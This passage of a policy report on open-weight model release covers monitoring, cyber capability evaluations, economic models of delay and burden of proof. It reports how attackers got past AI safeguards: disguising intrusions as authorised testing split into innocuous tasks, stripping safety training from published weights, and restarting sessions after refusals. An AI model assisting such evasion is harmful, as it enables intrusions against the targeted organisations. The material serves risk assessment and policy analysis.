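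Zhang divides each of his six attributes of an attacker, such as money or technical skill with AI, into four or five levels, some of them based on past cases. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, has little money, can use a university laboratory and has been planning for months. This person already knows the basic biology, so a developer should recruit participants with doctorates and test whether the model helps them plan. Active Site's undergraduates would be poor substitutes. The other example is a group of five criminals with rented servers and a week to make money. For them, he suggests testing over several sessions whether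 the model speeds up research on a target.

Evaluators could disagree about the ratings. Zhang describes the graduate student as having little experience with AI beyond consumer apps, yet gives him the second level of technical skill, which means he can run a model on his own system. Another evaluator might reasonably choose the lowest level and design an easier test.

All six attributes also describe what attackers can do. They don't indicate how many such people exist or how likely they are to act, so developers can't use a profile to convert a trial result into a probability of harm. The practical use of a profile is to stop a developer from picking an attacker to suit the results. Zhang wants developers to publish their profiles in advance and have an outside body check that the tests match them. For open weights, the profiles would have to include experts as well as novices, because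 the developer can't stop either from downloading the model.

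## What monitoring shows before and after the weights are public

An uplift trial measures what volunteers can do with a model when researchers ask them to try, but only monitoring real use shows what people do on their own. Drug regulators monitor use before and after a medicine moves from prescription to over-the-counter sale, first through years of prescriptions and then through reports of harm from customers who chose the medicine themselves. An AI developer can monitor use much more closely than that while it hosts a model, but it loses most of that ability on the day it publishes the weights.

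### Reports of harm from medicines

In an adverse-event report, a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells the regulator that someone fell ill after taking a medicine. The medicine may not have caused the illness, so the regulator's staff look for patterns across many reports. By the time a company applies for a switch, the staff may have decades of reports to search.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to regulators. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 82% to 98%. If a regulator receives 30 reports of liver injury from one drug, the median implies about 500 injuries, but there could easily have been 170 or 1,500. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so the regulator needs sales or prescription figures to estimate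 a rate.

Under-reporting does less damage to comparisons over time, provided the share of injuries reported stays the same. If people report 6% of injuries every year, twice as many reports means twice as many injuries. But a newspaper story can set off a surge of reports, and a switch to open sale can reduce reporting, because someone who buys her own tablets may never mention them to a doctor. Few reports in the first year on open sale are therefore weak evidence of safety.

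Reports are most useful as warnings for researchers to check. American companies sold phenylpropanolamine without a prescription in cold remedies and diet pills. For about two decades, doctors reported occasional strokes among people taking it. Researchers at Yale then compared stroke patients with similar people who had not had a stroke, and found a higher risk of stroke among women who took the drug to lose weight. In November 2000, the FDA asked companies to stop selling it.

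### Codeine in Australia

Regulators can also put a medicine back on prescription. Australian pharmacists used to sell, without a prescription, tablets that combined a low dose of codeine, an opioid, with paracetamol or ibuprofen. Some buyers became dependent on the codeine and took far more tablets than the label allowed, and the other ingredient damaged their liver or stomach. In 2010 the authorities tightened pharmacists' control of sales and limited pack sizes. The harm continued, and from February 1, 2018, Australians needed a prescription for any product containing codeine.

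Rose Cairns of the University of Sydney and colleagues compared the months before and after the change. Calls about codeine overdoses to the country's largest poisons centre fell by about half, and so did national codeine sales. The researchers found no matching rise in calls about the stronger codeine products that doctors already prescribed.

The study had no comparison group, because the rule changed across the whole country at once, and it didn't measure how many people with ordinary pain went without relief. Under-reporting affects this evidence too, since many overdoses never lead to a phone call. But a change in people's willingness to phone would not easily explain such a large, sudden drop. The decision to change the rule was slower than its effect and came nearly eight years after the first restrictions.

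### What the provider of a hosted model can see

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use without waiting for outside reports. It can see who opened an account, how they paid, what they asked, what the model answered and which requests a filter blocked. It usually can't see what the customer did with the answer, and under some business contracts it keeps no record of the customer's requests.

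In comments to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With a downloaded model of similar ability, the hackers could have worked on their own hardware without using OpenAI's service.

Anthropic disclosed a more serious case in November 2025. Hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to carry out most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. They had presented the attacks as authorised security testing and split them into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic traced the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. By then the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets, so even a provider with full logs may notice misuse only after it has succeeded.

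Malicious use may also become harder to recognise. In a study of its malicious users, Anthropic found that the most dangerous ones stood out by the techniques they asked for. As such requests become more common, Anthropic expects a better sign to be the code that attackers build around the model so that it can chain the stages of an attack together by itself. That code typically runs on the attacker's own computer, so the provider can only infer it from the pattern of requests.

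Reports like these describe methods of misuse in detail but give little information about how common it is. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that the use of Claude to write phishing messages fell by 8.6% in Anthropic's data. Because that figure covers only people Anthropic caught, it can't be used to estimate what share of all customers are malicious or how many malicious users went unnoticed. The law firm adds that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

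### Why filtered use is a poor guide

When a filter blocks misuse of a hosted model, it also prevents the provider from seeing what the user would have done next. Suppose a customer asks the model to find a flaw in a company's payroll software, gets a refusal and gives up. The provider's log contains one blocked request. If he had the weights, he might have removed the refusals, found the flaw, written the attack and used it. The log shows little misuse because the safeguards worked, and publication removes those safeguards.

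A developer considering open release should therefore treat blocked attempts as a sign of demand. If a filter stopped 400 serious requests for attack code in a month, the relevant number for open release is closer to 400 than to the handful that got through. This estimate is still rough, because some of the 400 would have come from security researchers or people testing the filter out of curiosity, and it leaves out attackers who didn't ask because they expected to be blocked.

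OpenAI's release of GPT-2 shows that a lack of observed misuse can be weak evidence of safety. OpenAI told NTIA that it had published the full model in 2019 after it "did not observe significant misuse effects" from the smaller versions. But people had downloaded those versions and were running them privately, so OpenAI could have noticed only the effects that became public. The decision turned out well, mainly because GPT-2 couldn't do much harm. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, partly so that it could adjust access if harmful uses appeared.

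### No serious misuse in 10,000 accounts

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts chosen at random and find no serious misuse. If the true share of misusers is *p*, the chance of finding none among *n* accounts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies to reviewed accounts as well as to failed attacks in a safety case. For 10,000 accounts the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 people among a million users.

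The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every case of misuse they look at. If they catch only a share *s* of the cases, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *s*):

| Accounts reviewed, no misuse found | Misusers still possible among a million users | The same, if reviewers catch half of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 million | 1 | 2 |

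A review of 10,000 accounts that found no misuse would be compatible with 5,000 misusers in a million if reviewers caught only 6% of misuse, the same share of adverse reactions that doctors report.

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Whether 300 misusers would be tolerable depends on what they could do with the model. That would be a very good result for spam, but if the model could help someone start an epidemic, even one capable misuser might be too many, and no realistic review of accounts could rule that person out. Monitoring is therefore good evidence that misuse is uncommon, but poor evidence that a rare disaster won't happen.

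A shorter trial leaves a higher incident rate possible. If a developer watched 10,000 accounts for two weeks, as long as Z.ai waited before publishing GLM-5.3, and saw no incidents, there could still be up to 3 incidents per 10,000 accounts every two weeks. At that rate, a million users would have up to 7,800 incidents a year. If the developer watched the same accounts for 24 weeks, the monitoring period HRA Pharma planned for norgestrel, and again saw nothing, the limit would fall to 650 a year.

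Even that calculation overstates what a short period can show, because it assumes that misuse happens at a steady rate from the first day. People need time to learn what a new model can do, and someone who plans an attack for months will look like an ordinary customer in the first two weeks. Early customers are also not a random sample of the people who will later download the model, since vetted partners are among the groups least likely to misuse it.

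### Watching a model after publication

Once the weights are public, the developer can still count downloads, but the count is a poor measure of use. A company that downloads a model once may serve it to 50,000 employees, while an automated testing system may download the same files every night. The count also misses copies shared through file-sharing networks or private servers.

Researchers can learn more from altered copies. People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face often name the model they started from, so anyone can list a model's declared descendants. In 2025, Bahrad Sokhansanj used such public records to find about 8,600 repositories of models whose safety training had been weakened or removed. The 20 altered models he tested complied with about 80% of unsafe requests, compared with about 19% for unaltered ones. His study shows that the alterations work and that many people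 share them, but not how anyone used the altered models. It also misses versions that were kept private.

Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute came closer to measuring harm. They searched public hosting sites for image models adapted to depict particular individuals and found nearly 35,000, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times between late 2022 and 2025. Women made up 96% of the people depicted. These models have so few innocent uses that the downloads alone are alarming. Downloads of a general-purpose language model without refusals are harder to interpret, because a novelist or a security tester may also want one.

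Incident reports start from the harm and work backwards. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mostly on news stories, so they overrepresent strange events and those with famous victims. A victim of fraud seldom knows whether a model wrote the message, let alone which one. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers of open models cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, and users can remove any hidden marks meant to identify AI-generated text or images. Bengio and colleagues find that cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe they are is limited.

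The reporting rate for open-weight models is low, as it is for medicines, but it is also unknown, and nobody knows how many people use the models. A drug regulator can at least compare 30 reported liver injuries with the number of packs sold.

### Closed models as an early warning

Developers and governments can look ahead by studying a dangerous ability in the strongest closed models before open ones acquire it, as NTIA proposed with its leading indicators. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains how the UK institute estimated that open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

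The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model may stall when it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

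The institute didn't tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month, on July 16, and planned to publish the weights by July 27, which left 11 days for outsiders to test it first. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest closed models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps are harder, so the step counts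 understate the remaining gap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which used a different set of tests, found that Kimi K3 had begun to solve problems that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models had started solving them in early 2026.

The next warning came on December 1 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. OpenAI's two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI had expected it to resist models for much longer.

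AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so testers could see what the models can do without waiting for a customer to get past a filter, as they must when relying on hosted logs. However, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, rightly treated the result as an early warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027 and told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet before then. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so with a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach comparable ability between March and June.

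A developer of open models can use the same warning. When a closed model passes a test like Zero Energy, the developer knows which test to run on its own next model, with the safeguards removed, before it publishes anything. The warning fails if an open model acquires an ability first, or if the gap becomes shorter than the time it takes to install a patch.

### What attackers were using in late 2026

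On November 24, 2026, three NCSC officials wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out an attack by itself. Security firms had written these programs for authorised practice attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

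The officials attributed the lower cost and greater speed of the attacks to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply unauthorised access to hosted models, so the statement covers both open and closed models, and the NCSC did not say how many attacks used each. It named no model, gave no figure for the rise and did not claim that the attacks would have been impossible without open weights. GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, just before the rise began, but the timing alone does not show that it contributed. Investigators would need to connect the model to actual attacks.

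Other evidence does show attackers using open models. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui said older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of these groups, because the safeguards were easy to overcome and an attacker who met a refusal could start a new session. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder gave an agent a target and very little instruction. The agent found a flaw in how the site handled database queries and exploited it within 90 minutes.

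If older models are good enough for these attacks, holding back the newest one would not have stopped them. That favours the marginal-risk argument for openness, at least for simple break-ins. The attacks also show that a model that looked harmless on its own can become dangerous when somebody later builds a better framework around it. Tests of DeepSeek's model on its release date, for example, could not have included Artex.

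The NCSC reported that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it saw. The agents also try so many things so quickly that they are easy to detect, although a future framework might make them harder to detect.

Such evidence arrives slowly. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen a corresponding increase in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the marked rise it had seen began in September. The three statements don't measure quite the same thing, and greater attention to AI may have led victims to report more. Even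 so, a developer that had checked the official record in October and found no harm would have been checking during the rise.

### After a bad release

When a developer or a government concludes that a published model is dangerous, it usually starts by asking hosting sites to remove it. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removal would probably have worked better if the hosts had acted together. A legal ban can also pressure these hosts, but it has the same limits.

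The developer can also publish a repaired version, but it can't make anyone install it. A hospital will probably install it after hearing about the fault, but someone who wants to use the fault won't.

A warning can reach people who have never used the model. The developer knows best what its model does well, so it can describe the attacks to expect and the traces they leave. The FBI issued an alert of this kind about Artex. Vendors can then patch the flaws the model can find. But attackers can work backwards from a published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so organisations need to install patches quickly. In December, the NCSC advised them to patch internet-connected systems within hours rather than days. Many can't, and the NCSC told those with equipment too old to patch to take it offline.

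David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials behind the November account, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, because nobody yet trusts an AI agent to defend a network without supervision. An agent defending a hospital might shut down the hospital's own systems by mistake, while an attacker can tolerate many mistakes because they happen on somebody else's system.

In biology, the useful defences lie outside AI, and no software update will help. In its comments to NTIA, OpenAI suggested better checks by companies that make DNA to order and public health systems that can spot a new outbreak early. These defences would work against any model, open or closed, but they take years to build.

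## How much irreversibility should raise the standard

Because nobody can take back published weights, a developer has reason to want more evidence before publishing a model than before hosting it. How much more depends largely on what the developer could learn by waiting and on what other companies release in the meantime.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out the logic of such choices for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that someone could develop but never restore, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result that year. If the owner expects to learn later what the land is worth in its natural state, preserving it for now has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses, because the owner can still develop it afterward.

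OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. The income from farming is known, but the ecological value of the forest may turn out to be high or low. An owner who waits to find out gets 140 in total by clearing the forest in either case. Keeping it brings 320 if its value is high and 60 if it is low. An owner who waits and then chooses therefore ends up with 320 or 140, while one who promised today to preserve the forest forever would end up with 320 or 60.

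The "quasi-option value" is the expected gain from waiting instead of immediately making the better of the two commitments. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse and more information is coming. Allowing codeine to be sold without a prescription was reversible in Australia, because regulators could correct the mistake by requiring prescriptions again. If no new information is coming, an owner who waits will have to make the same guess next year.

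The option argument differs from a general rule of precaution, which calls for holding back from something that might do great harm even if people will never know more than they do now. The option argument uses ordinary expected values, doesn't assume any dislike of risk, and supports delay only if people can learn something by waiting. Someone who wants to keep weights private when there is nothing more to learn needs another reason, such as the size of the possible harm.

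A developer that has properly compared publishing now with publishing later has already included option value, so adding a further penalty for lost options would count it twice.

Later economists disputed whether the result holds when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) concluded that it holds widely and that the genuine exceptions are rather special. The dispute matters little here because publishing weights is close to the all-or-nothing choice in the original work.

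The size of the gain in practice is less clear. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. For a developer with a poor estimate of the harm its model could do, improving that estimate would probably also matter more than accounting for option value.

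### A worked release decision

Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 20 if the model proves harmless and a loss of 100 if it proves harmful. The developer puts the chance of harmlessness at 85%. Publishing now is worth:

0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 2

That is better than never publishing, which is worth zero. But the developer can also wait one period, which costs 4 of the benefit and reveals whether the model is harmful. It then publishes only a harmless model:

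0.85 × 16 + 0.15 × 0 = 13.6

The option value is the difference, 11.6, and it comes from irreversibility. If the developer could recall the weights after one period and so limit the loss to 10, publishing at once would be worth 15.5, and there would be no reason to wait.

With the same numbers, a developer that had to choose today between publishing and never publishing should publish if the chance of harm is below 16.7% (20/120). If it can wait, it should publish immediately only if that chance is below 3.8% (4/104). The option to wait therefore raises the confidence it needs that the model is harmless from about 83% to 96%.

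The standard should be higher when less is lost by waiting. If people could use a hosted version in the meantime and the loss from waiting were only 1, the limit would fall to about 1%. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, similarly treats a small trial as a third choice between full commitment and waiting, because a trial teaches the company things that waiting alone wouldn't. However, waiting has a value of −1.4 for a developer that will publish whatever it finds, since it takes the loss from the delay and then releases the harmful model anyway.

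Now let a rival publish an equally dangerous model during the wait, with probability *q*. If the models are harmful, the loss of 100 happens even though the developer held back. Waiting is then worth:

13.6 − 15*q*

At *q* = 0.5 this is 6.1, still better than 2. The advantage disappears when *q* exceeds about 0.77.

This calculation assumes that the rival's model is harmful exactly when the developer's is, that a second release does no extra damage, and that the developer cares as much about harm from the rival's model as from its own. If a second harmful release did add more than about 23 to the loss, waiting would be better even if the rival were certain to publish. The calculation also treats *q* as fixed, although the rival may be more willing to wait if the developer does, or may hurry to win the developer's customers.

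### When waiting teaches little

It is generous to assume that one period of waiting settles the question. Let *s* be the chance that it exposes a harmful model, and suppose the developer publishes whenever it finds nothing wrong. Without a rival, waiting is worth 15*s* − 1.4, so it beats immediate release only if *s* is above about 0.23. With a rival, *s*(1 − *q*) has to be above that figure:

| Chance that waiting exposes a harmful model | Waiting is better if the chance of a rival release is below |
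|---|---|
| 100% | 77% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 20% | Waiting is never better |

The right row for a few weeks of monitoring depends on the harm. It may be near the top of the table for common misuse, such as fraud, but at the bottom for a rare catastrophe, which monitoring can't rule out. A developer could learn more in the same time by having outsiders alter and test the model.

Some harms may not appear at a small scale. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, and note that a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been in use for long enough. A trial could therefore miss a harm if it is too small or too brief. Their mathematical model supports having a regulator cap how fast a technology can spread and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. A provider could follow such a cap on a hosted service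 by admitting more users each month, but could not do so after publishing the weights.

### Whom a delay holds back

The worked example counts all harm together, regardless of who causes it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers act mainly when access is easy. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that protect themselves, often with little money.

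When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute. If a group finds one at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is:

e^(−λ*t*)

Publishing a model's weights gives new capability only to people who don't yet have a substitute. Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers obtain one at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After a year, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute, defenders have a 50% chance, and opportunistic attackers have almost none. On these numbers, withholding the weights works best against opportunistic attackers, and it delays defenders more than it delays sophisticated attackers such as a foreign intelligence service.

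That order follows from the rates he chose. In one of his counterexamples, attackers find substitutes slowly and defenders quickly, and publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers. The order can also flip if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

He then compares four release policies by their total benefit to society minus harm, in arbitrary units. He repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

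| Policy | Result with his main assumptions | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, public weights later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards help in this model because they deter some opportunists, even though sophisticated attackers remove them. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

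The share of combinations in which a policy wins depends on the ranges Commey chose for his assumptions, so it isn't the probability that the policy is right. Controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it was almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Commey also chose how heavily to penalize irreversibility, so his results can't show how large that penalty should be. His analysis leaves out option value because nobody in it learns during the delay whether the AI model is dangerous. His work can help a developer judge how much protection a delay provides, but the developer would have to add the value of what it might learn in that time.

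### Whether defenders can use a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders' safety depends on the gap between their capability and the attackers', not on the level both have reached. If both sides get a model on the same day, defenders may have to work hard just to stay as safe as they were. Giving only defenders early access creates a protective gap, but the developer has to weigh that protection against the drawbacks of delaying the wider release.

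Commey adds that defenders gain nothing until they have deployed their protection. They have to finish before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy at rate μ and attackers find substitutes at rate λ, the chance of success within a window of length τ is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

His main assumption for μ is 2.5 per year, which means an average deployment time of about five months. With a two-week window, which Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3, the chance would be only 9%. A six-month window would raise it to 60%, but even an unlimited window would raise it only to 72%, because attackers sometimes act first. These rates are not estimates for GLM-5.3, whose partners may have worked much faster, but they show why the developer needs to know how long deployment takes before it sets a date.

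### Minimum evidence for a release decision

Commey lists the minimum evidence that each kind of decision-maker should collect. In plainer terms, it is:

| Decision-maker | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developer | How soon each group could find a substitute; results of malicious fine-tuning; which users publication would newly enable; how much safeguards hinder legitimate work; extreme scenarios |
| Cloud or API provider | How users evade account controls; how concentrated abuse is; how often refusals block real incident responders; what the logs cover; whether users move to other services |
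| Organisation adopting the model | Full running costs; speed; where data must stay; need for customisation; risk of changes by the vendor; its own security skills |
| Security and open-source community | Time from access to a tested patch; how many maintainers are covered; how fast fixes spread; what attackers gain from the work |
| Regulator | Substitutes available worldwide; market concentration; enforcement across borders; incident data; risks that rise with capability |

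The fourth row covers the progress of the people the model might harm, which most developers' plans describe in much less detail than tests of the model.

Much of this evidence doesn't exist yet. Commey lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group needs to find a substitute and how much harm would come from attackers whom only public release would enable. AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks is some evidence, but a particular group may still be unable to use a matching model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download it but be unable to run it.

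He also wants each decision to state what would reopen it, such as new foreign weights or a large fall in running costs. This rule is sensible while the model is still on the developer's servers, but much less useful after the weights are published.

### The lasting costs of keeping weights private

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that withholding weights can have lasting effects too, even though the developer can reverse the decision by publishing them later. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, so most countries can't train an advanced model of their own. Without weights to download, their ministries and hospitals have to send data to foreign companies and come to depend on them. Other users turn to informal sources that nobody supervises.

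The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also can't reverse the warming that occurs while they wait. When both choices have permanent effects, irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting.

In the worked example without a rival, a permanent loss from waiting would have to exceed 11.6 to cancel the advantage of waiting. That is more than half the benefit of a harmless release, and holding back one model for a few months seems unlikely to cause so large a loss. A rule that kept every strong model private for years could do far more damage, since small losses might add up, as might small risks from successive releases.

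Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. A ministry that depends on one provider can switch to another, but it has to rewrite software and retrain staff, and switching gets more expensive as the ministry builds more around the first model. The US export order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 showed that the danger of depending on one provider is real, but Anthropic could restore the service once the government lifted the order.

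Concentrated power is harder to undo, because those who have it can use it to resist change. Commey notes that a company that earns money from controlled access may prefer more restriction than is good for society, whether or not it improves security. Publishing weights would weaken that company's power over its customers, but it would do much less to reduce the concentration of chips, especially if the model is as large as Kimi K3.

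Gomes considers the objection that the divide is temporary. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He replies that training remains expensive and that a cheap foreign service still creates dependence. Both points are fair, but many countries can already build on older open models. If one more model is withheld, they lose only its advantage over the best one they can download. This applies the marginal test to benefits.

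His evidence that restriction drives people to unsupervised sources is weaker. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling shows demand for hardware and the survey is about employers' bans, so neither shows what people do when a developer withholds weights.

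Gomes himself expects fewer people to leave supervised services if a restriction comes with alternatives, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud. A developer could add contracts that guarantee continued service and keep customers' data in their own country. This would reduce the lasting harm from delaying the release of open weights, though customers would still have to rely on the developer's promise.

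### When waiting makes a model safer to release

A delay can reduce the danger even if the developer learns nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how their model can allow for this by letting a dangerous technology become safe as people build defences. They assume that this change is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology is widely used.

If there is no rival in the worked example and new defences cut the possible loss from 100 to 50 during the wait, publishing afterwards is worth 13.6 − 7.5 = 6.1, compared with 2 for publishing now. Any cut in the possible loss of more than about 23% would justify the delay.

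However, defenders have to use the time. Commey would tie release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems instead of a date. In the United States, some of the evidence for those milestones could come from Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026. It is meant to check reports of software flaws found with AI and pass them to government and infrastructure defenders. The announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

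Progress in one place may also depend on progress elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues recall that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work. A hospital that has patched its systems might likewise have to stop operating if its laboratory or payroll supplier hasn't patched theirs.

Waiting is also risky, since attackers may already have other models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of the pace of AI development, finds that postponing a period of safety research is worthwhile only if the later gain in protection outweighs both the protection lost earlier and the exposure during the pause. Applied to a model release, this finding supports giving defenders access at the start of the wait.

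The same weights can also become more dangerous over time. Cheaper computing lets more people run them, and new attack software can draw more capability from an old model, as Artex has shown. If these changes outpace the defences, a model that was already too risky will become riskier within months.

Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. They cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defences against biological attacks take years to build, so a developer that withholds a model because of biological risk should either expect a long wait or remove the dangerous ability before releasing the weights.

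## Who must prove what, and to whom

A developer and a regulator can agree on a model's test results and still disagree about releasing the model, because each thinks the other has to make the case. The phrase "burden of proof" covers three things that American lawyers distinguish. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be.

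A government can assign each of these separately. It could make developers run every test and hand over the results, yet still allow any release that the results don't show to be dangerous. Someone who says developers "should have to prove safety" may want only the testing and disclosure, or may want every doubtful model kept private, which is a much larger demand.

### How drug law divides the burden

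For medicines, the burden of production falls on the company. The law requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show that the drug is safe when people use it as the label directs. The word "reasonably" means that a company doesn't have to run every conceivable test.

The company also bears the burden of persuasion. The same section of the Act requires the FDA to refuse an application if it has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe. When a switch to over-the-counter sale fails, the drug stays on prescription, so patients can still get it from a doctor. An AI developer that can't justify open release can similarly fall back on hosted access.

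The FDA sets much of the standard of proof before a study begins, and the error rates it recommends put the company at a disadvantage. Under the FDA's guidance on label studies, a label that people understand just well enough to meet the target should have a 2.5% chance of passing. The guidance allows a 10% to 20% chance of failing for a label that is as good as the company hopes. The FDA relaxed the standard for norgestrel by accepting missed targets, but the company still had to persuade the agency.

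Under 21 CFR 310.200, the FDA's commissioner or "any interested person" may also propose switching a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale. In 1998 the insurer Blue Cross of California petitioned to switch the allergy drugs Claritin, Allegra and Zyrtec, which would have spared it the cost of covering them. The manufacturers objected, but the FDA's advisers voted in 2001 that all three were safe enough. Claritin's maker then applied for the switch and got it in 2002. The FDA still made the decision, but the petition brought the evidence up for debate sooner than the companies wanted. An outsider could hardly do the same for a closed AI model, because only the developer has the weights to test.

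### How much doubt a release can tolerate

The standard of proof should depend on the stakes, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose that publishing a harmless model gains *B*, publishing a harmful one costs *H*, and keeping the weights private is worth zero. If *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, publishing is worth:

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

This is above zero only when:

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

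If *H* equals *B*, the limit is 50%, which is the "more likely than not" standard of most civil lawsuits. If *H* is 99 times *B*, the limit is 1%.

*B* should include only what open weights add to hosted access. If a hosted service already provides three quarters of the benefit, the 1% limit falls to about 0.25%. Likewise, *H* should include only the added harm, so the limit rises when similar models are already public. The option to wait and learn more lowers the limit.

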